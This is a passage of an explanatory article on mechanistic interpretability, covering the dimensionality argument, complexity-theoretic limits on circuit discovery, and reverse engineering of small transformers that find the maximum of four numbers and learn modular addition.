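# Why large neural networks are hard to reverse engineer, and why researchers study small models or single behaviours

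## The argument from dimensionality and three answers to it

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Engineers choose a network's layout and training process, but nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows. Training produces that procedure in the form of a large collection of numbers. Researchers try to work back from the numbers to the procedure, which they usually call reverse engineering. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses.

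Much of this research is on toy models, networks that are tiny by commercial standards and do one artificial task, such as adding two numbers. Much of the rest is on one narrow behaviour of a larger network, using inputs chosen to isolate it. The usual justification is dimensionality, meaning that a network of any practical size has more possible inputs and internal states than anyone could examine one at a time. This is true, but people draw conclusions of very different strength from it, and only the weakest follows from the number of inputs and states alone.

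### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets the parameters, which then stay fixed. The numbers the network computes between input and output are called activations, and they change with every input. Networks compute in layers, each using the activations of the layer before. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each unit, or "neuron", takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a layer produces 768 activations, they can be pictured as a single point in a 768-dimensional activation space. The input space is the set of all inputs the network could receive.

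Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and they score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Most are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as first converting each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector begins the residual stream, a running total at each position in the text. Every later layer adds its result to this total. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer transforms the total at each position separately, and a last step converts the final total into scores for the next token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues began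 with transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs, partly because they had made much less progress on MLPs.

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. One example is the presence of a car in a photograph. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers test such claims by ablation, in which they replace a component's activation with zero, its average, or some other value, and see what the network can no longer do. When the replacement value comes from a run on a different input, this is called activation patching. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes, not just the answers it gives. Many papers on circuits use the word more narrowly and call a circuit faithful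 if it reproduces the network's output on some set of inputs when run on its own, though the same circuit may fail to do so on other inputs.

### Counting inputs and internal states

A transformer that reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and a computer can run it on all of them. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 of them at once, which gives 50,257^1,024, or about 10^4814, possible full-length inputs. For comparison, physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

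Faster computers would barely help with this. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible inputs by 50,257, so a machine a billion times faster could cover inputs less than two tokens longer in the same time.

Internal states are just as numerous. The smallest version of GPT-2 keeps 768 numbers in its residual stream at each position. Treating each number as only "on" or "off" still leaves 2^768 patterns, about 10^231. The network will never reach most of these, but a researcher who knows nothing else about the 768 numbers cannot tell which patterns matter and cannot check them all.

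### Olah's essay

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, applies the curse of dimensionality to interpretability. The curse is that the volume of a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Machine learning researchers normally ask how a system can learn a function over so large a space without an exponential amount of data. Olah asks instead how a person can understand such a function without an exponential amount of time.

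One objection is that nobody needs to understand the whole space. Nearly all of GPT-2's 10^4814 inputs are gibberish, and nearly all possible images are noise. Real inputs occupy a small region, which researchers call the data manifold, and it might be enough to understand the network there. Olah, who was once invested in this approach, replies that the region still has a great many dimensions. An arbitrary object could enter any natural photograph from any side, and each such change would produce another natural photograph. A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion for text. If only two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens were plausible at each position in a 1,024-token passage, there would still be 2^1024 plausible passages, or about 10^308.

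Looking only at real inputs can also change the conclusion. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a small example using a program that classifies handwritten digits. Each image is represented as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 distinct test images, 11 blocks are enough to determine every prediction. Over all 4^16 combinations of values, about 4.3 billion, 15 blocks are necessary. Looking only at the test images would therefore miss four blocks that affect the program's output. How much this matters depends on whether the inputs where those four blocks matter occur in use, since most of the 4.3 billion combinations presumably don't look like digits.

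Olah then describes three responses. Researchers can study toy networks with low-dimensional inputs, which avoids the problem and makes full understanding easy. They can study how a network behaves near one input, which is roughly what saliency maps do by marking the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive. (Anthropic's later explanations of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles single prompts are local in a similar sense.) Finally, they can read the parameters, which are a finite description of everything the network does.

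A complete account of a toy network may not apply to a large one, and an explanation of a network's behaviour on one input does not justify conclusions about the next. Olah hopes to understand networks by interpreting their parameters, because only that approach could explain a large network over its whole input space.

### Reading a network like a compiled program

Olah supports this hope by comparing neural networks to compiled computer programs. A compiled program is a long string of binary instructions, and it too may accept an astronomical number of inputs. Reverse engineers still work out what such programs do, because the code describes the program's behaviour without listing it case by case. A network's parameters correspond to the program binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and its activations to the program's memory. A neuron, or a direction in activation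 space, corresponds to a variable.

The simplest transformer shows how a short description can cover a huge input space. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers at all. It converts the current token into a vector with a matrix W_E and converts that vector into scores for the next token with a matrix W_U, so its entire behaviour is the product

T = W_U W_E.

This product is a table with an entry for each pair of current and next tokens. After training, the entries approximate how likely one token is to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With a vocabulary of 64, the table has 4,096 entries. These determine the model's predictions for all 16,777,216 four-token inputs, because only the current token affects the prediction. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the table would have about 2.5 billion entries, which is a lot to read but far fewer than the 10^4814 possible inputs.

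Larger networks do not reduce to one table. Transformers that contain only attention layers are still linear enough that researchers can describe their operations in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, much as one can describe some functions in a program by their arguments and return value. In most networks this is not possible, and researchers have to know what the intermediate activations mean. In Olah's comparison with computer programs, a parameter is like the line of code y = x + 5, which one cannot understand without knowing what x and y stand for. A parameter specifies how one activation affects another, so one has to interpret both activations first.

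A compiled binary has no variable names, so the reverse engineer has to decide how to divide the memory into variables and then work out what each one holds. For networks, the equivalent task is to split the activations into pieces that a person can understand independently. If this works, one can learn what some hundreds or thousands of pieces mean instead of learning every combination, and the 10^231 patterns are no longer an obstacle. If it fails, the curse of dimensionality returns in activation space, and the finite list of parameters is of little use. Olah regards this splitting as arguably the central task of the field. He ranks it above modularity, the division of a program into separate blocks, because he calls the prospect of a program without coherent variables in memory "terrifying", while he considers one written as a single giant function difficult to follow.

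Individual neurons are the obvious candidates for the pieces, and there is some reason to expect them to work. Activation functions such as ReLU operate on one neuron at a time, which encourages training to line features up with neurons, much as processors that operate on bytes encourage programmers to keep related information within a byte. Olah calls this a privileged basis. A transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that connect to it, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no reason why any one of the 768 numbers in GPT-2's residual stream should mean anything alone.

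Even where a privileged basis exists, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are too, and conclude that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that partly overlap.

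Researchers also have no settled definition of the pieces, which they call features. The easy definition is that a feature is a meaningful property of the input that the network encodes as a direction, such as the curves and cars for which researchers found detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah finds this too centred on people, since a network might use properties for which humans have no concept. Some researchers call any function of the input a feature, but then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", and there is no way to tell a real variable from an arbitrary mixture. Olah prefers to define features as whatever independent units the representation decomposes into, or as the things that would each get their own neuron if the network had enough neurons. He concedes that this is fuzzier, and it also assumes that such units exist.

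### Three claims of different strength

People who cite the argument from dimensionality tend to conflate three claims: that exhaustive checking is impossible, that the number of parameters is finite, and that a readable decomposition exists.

A network the size of GPT-2 or larger has too many possible inputs to check exhaustively, and no plausible improvement in hardware will change that. But exhaustive checking is easy for a network with only 16,777,216 possible inputs.

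A network's parameters are, by construction, a long but finite description of it. *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil's article for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives 117 million parameters for OpenAI's first GPT model, 175 billion for GPT-3, 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 and around 200 billion for its successor, GPT-4o. At one parameter per second, a reader would need just under four years for the first GPT model and about 5,500 years for GPT-3. A large team could share the reading, but it would accomplish very little. Anyone can use the parameters to calculate the network's output on a given input, but running the network gives the same result. An explanation has to be shorter than the parameters, or at least organised so that a person can answer questions they could not answer from the bare list.

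The argument leaves open whether a decomposition exists that people can understand. Olah qualifies his claim that the parameters are a finite description with "if we can somehow understand them". The comparison with software is somewhat encouraging, but people wrote the operating system that the reverse engineer is taking apart, using named variables, so a readable version once existed. Nobody wrote the network, so it may never have had one. Car detectors and curve detectors suggest that parts of some networks are readable, but polysemantic neurons suggest that the most convenient way of dividing networks up, neuron by neuron, often fails. Neither observation settles whether a large language model has a readable decomposition. Such a decomposition might also cover most of what a network does and leave a remainder that nobody can summarise.

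How much decomposition is enough depends on the purpose. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs comes close to full understanding, an account of everything the network does. A researcher who wants to remove one unwanted behaviour from a model needs much less decomposition.

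### What complexity theory adds

Since all the parameters are available, one can ask how much computation it takes to get a useful answer from them. In complexity theory, a problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such algorithm exists for NP-hard problems. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard one for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. For problems that are complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, even checking a proposed solution is believed to be intractable.

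Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this to explanations of single predictions. They imagine an author who demands to know why a journal's machine-learning system rejected a paper. The author might ask for the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, or for a small set of facts that guaranteed rejection whatever else the paper contained, such as having more than ten pages in a font below 11 points. The author might also fix some facts and ask how many of the possible papers with those facts the system would accept. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is to answer these questions, and to check a proposed reason, for three kinds of model with yes/no inputs: free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees; perceptrons, which have no hidden layers; and multilayer perceptrons.

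| Question about one prediction | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k inputs guarantee the output? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this given set of inputs guarantee the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
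| How many completions of a partial input does the model accept? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers are quick to check, and #P is the counting counterpart of NP. Complete problems in either class are intractable under the standard conjectures. The multilayer perceptron is never easier to analyse than the other two models. Decision diagrams are easier to analyse than perceptrons for one question and harder for another, so even among simple models, which one is more interpretable depends on the question.

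The difficulty arises because a ReLU neuron can act as a logic gate. The expression relu(1 − x) computes NOT for an input of 0 or 1, and relu(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes AND. Anyone can therefore turn a logical formula into a network in polynomial time. Even with every parameter known, deciding whether any input makes that network output 1 means deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

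Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find circuits inside a network in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Their basic problem is to find, given a multilayer perceptron, one input and a number u, a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input. This is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Finding a set of at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output on one input is also NP-complete, as is the corresponding problem for patching. Under the usual conjectures, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it.

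An earlier proof by the same three researchers, in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024), shows where this comes from. They start from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k points that are all connected to each other. They turn the graph into a four-layer network with one neuron for each point, one for each connection, and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of size k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 exactly when the graph has such a group of k points. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly, and nobody expects such a method to exist. The problem stays hard even when experimenters can record and alter every neuron. The paper uses this result to challenge a hope, common in the cognitive sciences, that such access should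 make artificial networks much easier to explain than brains.

Barceló and colleagues proved, under a conjecture about a finer scale of difficulty, that finding a minimum change to an input is strictly easier for certain networks with 6 layers than for those with 36. Adolfi and colleagues found that keeping a network shallow does not make circuit-finding tractable. These results seem to conflict, but they are compatible because the first compares degrees of difficulty for a question about inputs, while the second concerns whether a question about circuits ever becomes easy. The second result is more relevant to anyone who chooses a small model in order to understand it, and it implies that reducing the number of layers is not enough.

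Some weaker questions are tractable. An algorithm can find neurons that respond strongly to one given set of inputs and weakly to another in polynomial time. The same is true of finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal changes that output. The full network reproduces its own output and an empty one generally does not, so if neurons are deleted one after another, some deletion must be the first to change the output. The circuit just before that deletion is quasi-minimal, though it may contain any number of superfluous neurons.

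Arthur Conmy and colleagues published a well-known automated method in 2023 that works in much this way, removing components one at a time when doing so has little effect on behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such a method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. That would explain the common complaints that automatically discovered circuits contain unnecessary parts and match the network on the test data but not on other inputs.

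### What worst-case hardness implies for trained networks

These theorems all concern the worst case: given the conjectures, they rule out a fast algorithm that is correct for every possible network. They do not establish that any particular network is hard to explain, and researchers built the networks in the proofs to encode graph problems and logical formulas. Trained networks might well have regularities that make circuits easy to find. A modest example from outside neural networks is the decision tree that Simas studied, whose structure made it possible to check all 4.3 billion input combinations without visiting each one.

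Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their own work. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but they say the evidence so far points the other way, and they suggest that the worst case captures a lower bound on real-world difficulty. This suggestion looks too strong. Their evidence is that existing methods often disagree with each other and return unfaithful circuits, which could happen either because the problem is hard on real networks or because the methods are poor. There was a similar gap in a claimed proof that no one can feasibly learn human-like intelligence from data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objected that the proof relied on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed. Adolfi and colleagues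 make no such assumption, since they claim only a worst-case result, but nothing so far connects that result to the networks people actually train.

The formal problems also require a circuit to match the network's output exactly, whereas researchers are often content with one that nearly reproduces its behaviour. The approximation results are about the size of the circuit, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximation of the output to future work. In practice, programs called SAT solvers can handle many large instances of NP-complete problems. Finding a sufficient circuit for a single input is NP-complete, so researchers can translate it into a form these programs accept, but they cannot do this efficiently for circuits that must match the network on every input. Formal work has continued since, for instance in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which is about automated circuit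 discovery with provable guarantees.

None of these results directly concerns whether a readable decomposition exists. A circuit in this formal sense is a set of neurons, and someone who had the smallest one would still need to find out what its neurons represent. A network might also have a short, clear explanation that no general algorithm could reliably find. A person might still find it by guessing at the mechanism and testing the guess, as researchers have in most of the successful cases.

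Limiting the total number of neurons does remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues don't include this number among the quantities they hold small, because limiting it would limit the size of the whole problem. Researchers who study toy models impose exactly this limit. A network with 20 neurons has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible circuits, and a computer can try them all. If the inputs are four tokens from a vocabulary of 64, it can also test any proposed explanation on every possible input.

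## A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Such a network has 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check them all, so researchers can use it to measure how much an explanation reduces the checking needed. They worked out how the networks find the largest number, used this to prove lower bounds on accuracy, and counted the arithmetic operations in each proof. Running a network on every input establishes its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. A good explanation should make it possible to prove nearly the same guarantee with far less computation.

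### How the network works

The network has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. Each of the 64 numbers is a token, the vectors have 32 dimensions, and the network has 8,320 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible ones. On average, the copies were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

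The network gives its answer at the last position. Apart from some small effects of position, its scores for the 64 possible answers are

scores = a₁C(t₁) + a₂C(t₂) + a₃C(t₃) + a₄C(t₄) + D(t₄).

Here t₁ to t₄ are the input numbers, and a₁ to a₄ are the shares of attention they receive. C(t) is the list of 64 scores the head contributes when it attends to the number t. D(t₄) is the contribution of the direct path, which bypasses the head and depends only on the last number. The attention shares come from a third table, A, which has an entry for each pair of last number and attended number. The network exponentiates the relevant entries and scales them to add up to 1. Multiplying the network's matrices gives all three tables. The division into attention, copying and a direct path comes from Elhage and colleagues' analysis of one-layer transformers without MLPs.

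The last number makes almost no difference to the entries in table A. The entries rise by an average of 1.236 for each step up in the attended number, so each step brings about 3.4 times as much attention. In table C, attending to a number t nearly always gives the highest score to the answer t. The head therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. The direct path contributes little.

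For the input 12, 40, 41, 7, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so the model outputs 41 by a wide margin. The input 40, 40, 41, 40 is harder because, at the average rate, 41 receives only 53% of the attention, and the small leftover terms might determine the output. Copying also fails for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

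Gross and colleagues checked this account on all 151 copies. When they set the effect of position on attention to zero, mean accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. By the usual standard of ablation, position doesn't matter and the explanation is nearly complete.

### A proof as a computation

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that takes the network's parameters and returns a number. The second is a written mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the parameters are. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The written argument is short by comparison, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs, and they do not count the time people spend studying the network. Their measure covers only the computation needed to check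 an explanation, whereas the theorems about circuit discovery concern the computation needed to find one.

The simplest program runs the network on every sequence and counts the correct answers. This takes about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion, and the bound equals the true accuracy. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a podcast episode from March 2025, Gross told Filan that it takes a minute or a minute and a half. At the other extreme, an empty program proves that accuracy is at least 0%. Running the network on fewer sequences can give any bound in between, and half the operations prove about half the accuracy. An explanation saves work only if it proves a higher accuracy than this with the same number of operations.

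An explanation usually leaves out some parts of the network. The program has to assume that those parts take whatever values would reduce accuracy the most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

### From every sequence to three numbers

The computation needed for brute force grows as v^(k+1)kd, where v is the size of the vocabulary, k the number of inputs and d the width of the vectors. Each input contributes a factor of v, and scoring the v possible answers contributes one more. With a vocabulary of 64, each additional input multiplies the computation by at least 64.

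The formula for the scores suggests a way to avoid this. The last number determines the direct path and the row of the attention table. Otherwise, each number only adds its own contribution to a weighted average, and a weighted average is never worse than its worst element. Suppose the largest number is 41, the last is 7, and the other two are 12 and 40. If the network is right when those other two positions both hold 12, both hold 40, both hold 41, or both hold 7, it must also be right when they hold 12 and 40.

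In principle, an average could put all its weight on a wrong number, and a proof that allowed for this would give a bound of 0%. Gross and colleagues instead proved a version of the argument that accounts for how much attention each number receives. This version reduces the problem to "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of these three, however long the sequence is.

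The program computes five tables once, the three described above and two small ones for the effects of position. It then goes through the combinations, including different numbers of copies of the third number, and calculates the attention shares for each. The total number of operations grows as v³k². For four inputs this is about 2^25, or 34 million, roughly a four-millionth of the number brute force needs. The program proves that accuracy is at least 95.3% on average. Most of the missing 4.6 percentage points are sequences that the network gets right but the program cannot confirm, because it uses the worst case for the order of the numbers and because one failure on a pure sequence rules out every mixture that depends on it.

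This large saving requires only a small part of the explanation. As Gross told Filan, one needs to know that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, but not that this number is the largest.

### Cheaper proofs and weaker guarantees

To reduce its computation below v³, the program has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers, which requires the rest of the explanation. Attention rises steeply with value, so numbers well below the largest receive almost none, and the program can treat them as one group and assume the worst about what they contribute. Numbers just below the largest do receive attention, so the program counts sequences that contain them as wrong. Doing this whenever another number came within three of the largest, for example, would alone count 17.5% of all sequences as wrong.

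Accuracy is also lost when the program takes worst cases separately. Suppose it needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only afford to vary two of the three variables at a time. It could add the minimum of f to the minimum of g, but these may occur at different values of y, a combination that no real input produces. Gross and colleagues reduce the error by moving the average of g over z, written ḡ(y), into the first term:

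min (f + g) ≥ min (f + ḡ) + min (g − ḡ).

This works well when g depends mostly on y. The trick raises the accuracy guaranteed by the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations (2^21).

Some variants of the program also use a simple approximation of the direct path and a bound on the remainder, instead of computing the path in full. The guarantee is 63.3% with a good method of bounding the remainder, but it falls to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16,777,216 sequences, with a cruder one. The sequences the program can still confirm are presumably almost all among the 64 that consist of one number repeated four times.

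| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations, four inputs | Bound, four inputs | Operations, ten inputs | Bound, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)kd | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^86 | 99.88% (estimated by sampling) |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^28 | 91.4% |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^23 | 67.4% |
| Sub-cubic, direct path approximated with the crude bound | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.0003% | 2^22 | about 0% |

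The formulas leave out constant factors, and the operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of two. The last proof needs fewer operations for the direct path, but table C still takes v²d operations, so for four inputs the saving is too small to change the rounded count.

According to the formulas, going from four inputs to ten multiplies the computation needed for brute force by 64⁶ × 2.5, or about 170 billion. It multiplies the computation for the cubic proof by 6.25 and for the sub-cubic proof by 2.75. Brute force on ten inputs would take about 250 times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. For twenty inputs, the cubic proof still guarantees 88.4% and runs in under two minutes, while brute force would take about 2^148 operations. The bounds loosen slowly as the sequences get longer, and Gross and colleagues did not have to devise new proofs for the longer sequences.

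Gross and colleagues could not find a way to check table C with substantially less computation. The table has 64 rows and 64 columns, but the information passes through only 32 dimensions, so the network cannot copy perfectly. They link their failure to a gap in their explanation, since they know that the network copies but cannot fully explain how it does so in so few dimensions.

### Unexplained dimensionality

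Gross and colleagues also wanted to measure how much understanding a proof uses. They define a proof's unexplained dimensionality as the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the proof's structural assumptions are correct. They calculate it by identifying the parts of the network that the proof treats as black boxes and counting the numbers needed to list all their outputs.

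Brute force treats the whole network as one black box. It has 64⁴ possible inputs and returns 64 scores for each, so the unexplained dimensionality is

64⁴ × 64 = 2^24 × 2^6 = 2^30,

or about 1.07 billion. In the cubic proof, the black boxes are the five tables. Three of them have 64 × 64 entries and the other two have 64 × 4, which makes 12,800 entries, or about 2^14. The sub-cubic proofs have between 2^12 and 2^13 unexplained dimensions. With ten inputs, the figure for brute force rises to 2^66, while the figure for the cubic proof is still about 2^14.

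Gross told Filan that a compact proof compresses the computation of running the network on every input. The proof is not a shorter description of the network, since the five tables have more entries than the network has parameters, because each table is a product of smaller matrices.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that those with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. They call this correlation suggestive, but some of it is unavoidable, since a program that must inspect every entry of a black box needs more operations when there are more entries. The measure also doesn't show whether an explanation is correct. The proof that guarantees 70.2% and the one that guarantees 0.0003% both have about 2^13 unexplained dimensions.

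The tightness of the bound is a better test of correctness. Several of the sub-cubic proofs replace the attention table with a very simple approximation, which fits some of the 151 networks better than others. Networks with a better fit tended to have tighter bounds, even for proofs of the same length. With the simplest way of handling the approximation error, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds for four inputs and 22% for twenty. This supports using bounds to grade how faithful an explanation is, though much of the variation must have other causes.

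### Compounding structureless errors

The bounds become loose mainly because of small parts of the network that nobody can explain. The attention table is the product of four matrices. Two convert the last number and the attended number into vectors, and the other two belong to the attention head. Nearly all of the product is one simple component, in which each entry is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. This component is about 620 times as large as the next largest. When Gross and colleagues removed the main components from the four matrices, what remained looked like random noise.

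In the network they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between any two numbers' attention scores by less than 1.85. One step in value is worth about 7 in the same units, so the noise has little effect. One can confirm this by multiplying the four leftover matrices, but that takes operations. A shorter proof has to bound the product using facts about each matrix separately, and the possible errors then multiply:

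- If the program does multiply the matrices and then computes the largest singular value of the result, which is the most it can stretch any vector, the bound on the error is 10.7.
- If it computes the largest singular value of each matrix and multiplies those, the bound is about 43.
- If it uses the Frobenius norm of each matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is cheaper to compute, the bound is 2,732.

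The attention scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440. A proof that must allow for an error of 2,732 guarantees nothing, because it cannot rule out that the network attends to the smallest number.

Multiplying the separate bounds amounts to assuming that each matrix stretches most in exactly the direction in which the one before it did. Unrelated matrices almost never line up like this, but proving that these four do not requires knowing how they fit together. Gross and colleagues found a partial remedy based on the largest difference between entries in each row. It reduces the bound to 5.7 without multiplying all four matrices, but a version that runs in time proportional to the number of parameters gives a bound of 97.

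Filan asked why one shouldn't just multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this is feasible here, and that even in large models it would not be so bad on its own. But most networks have nonlinear functions between the matrices, so the matrices can't simply be multiplied together. Considering every way those functions could interact comes close to running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors do not build up from layer to layer.

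Gross compares the difficulty to explaining how a person grows. A complete explanation would have to describe the processes of growth and also show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison. Interpretability researchers mostly do the first kind of work. He says essentially all of the length of his proofs comes from the second kind, which for him means bounding the difference between the idealised network and the real one.

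### Whether proof is too strict a standard

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation that funded the project, concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper, argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. This means proving that there is no hidden structure, which is notoriously hard even in pure mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π, though there is no known reason why it should not.

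ARC proposes to estimate the error terms instead of bounding them. In what it calls a heuristic explanation, one assumes that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and makes a best guess on that basis. For the digits of π, one would treat them as random and estimate that a tenth of them are zeros. Anyone can overturn such a conclusion by pointing out further structure. ARC notes that interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find that one curve detector feeds another, they assume that no other neuron cancels the connection, although they have not proved it. (ARC scores these explanations by a method called surprise accounting.)

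Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, drafted a heuristic explanation of the same network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms, and ARC reports that its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are. This is evidence that the error terms behave like random noise. It is weaker evidence that the method is useful, because simply testing the network on 10,000 random sequences would usually give its average accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points.

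The stronger reason to want an explanation is to rule out rare failures that random testing would miss. The proofs have an advantage here because they divide the inputs into cases and bound each case separately. Researchers can give dangerous cases more weight without changing the method, although the bounds may get much worse. A heuristic explanation could miss a rare failure that depends on structure nobody has found, such as a deliberately hidden backdoor. ARC hopes to address this by searching thoroughly for structure during training, but it was still designing the algorithms when the post was written.

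Gross and colleagues concede much of this. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees in future work, and they do not claim that their method will scale to larger models. They see compact proofs mainly as a way to measure the quality of an explanation, and they argue that difficulties in proving things about a network are really difficulties in understanding it. This is convincing for table C, where they can identify something they do not understand, but less so for structureless noise. If there is nothing in the noise to understand, a loose bound results from the strictness of proof rather than a defect in the explanation.

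By early 2025 Gross had moved somewhat closer to ARC's position. He told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and turned into a way of grading interpretability. He did not expect proofs about unmodified deployed language models to be more compact than running the model on every input and merging nearly identical cases. He thought proofs might be possible for high-stakes uses if developers were willing to change the model first, and he was advising projects that fine-tuned networks to suppress noise that has no function.

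He and others had also extended the method to networks that learn modular addition and other group operations. The techniques for bounding errors carried over unchanged, which suggests that researchers do not have to reinvent this tedious part for each task. Another project, then about four weeks old, applied the same ideas to a small language model using a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of all layers at once as a combination of a few learned features. Gross expected that the resulting bounds would almost certainly be vacuous. The project aimed to find which features interact in ways that the crosscoder's description leaves out, and so where more interpretability work is needed. Where people need guarantees, he thought it would usually be easier to have an AI system write a conventional program and then prove things about that program.

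## A transformer that learned modular addition

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse engineered a small transformer that has an MLP, unlike the network that finds the largest of four numbers. The transformer adds two whole numbers modulo 113, meaning it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 20 becomes 7. This is the best-known reverse engineering of a toy model. Later researchers found that this analysis left part of the network unexplained, and that similar networks can do the same sum in a different way.

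### The task and grokking

The network reads a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons, and its matrices contain about 227,000 parameters. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs, so it had evidently memorised the training data. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Power and colleagues had reported such late jumps in 2022 and called them grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

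### Adding by rotation

Picture the numbers from 0 to 112 at equal intervals around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. To add b to a, one starts at a and turns through the angle that belongs to b, and sums above 112 wrap around automatically. The network does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the angle from one number to the next is w = 2πk/113. The calculation has four steps:

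1. The embedding matrix converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
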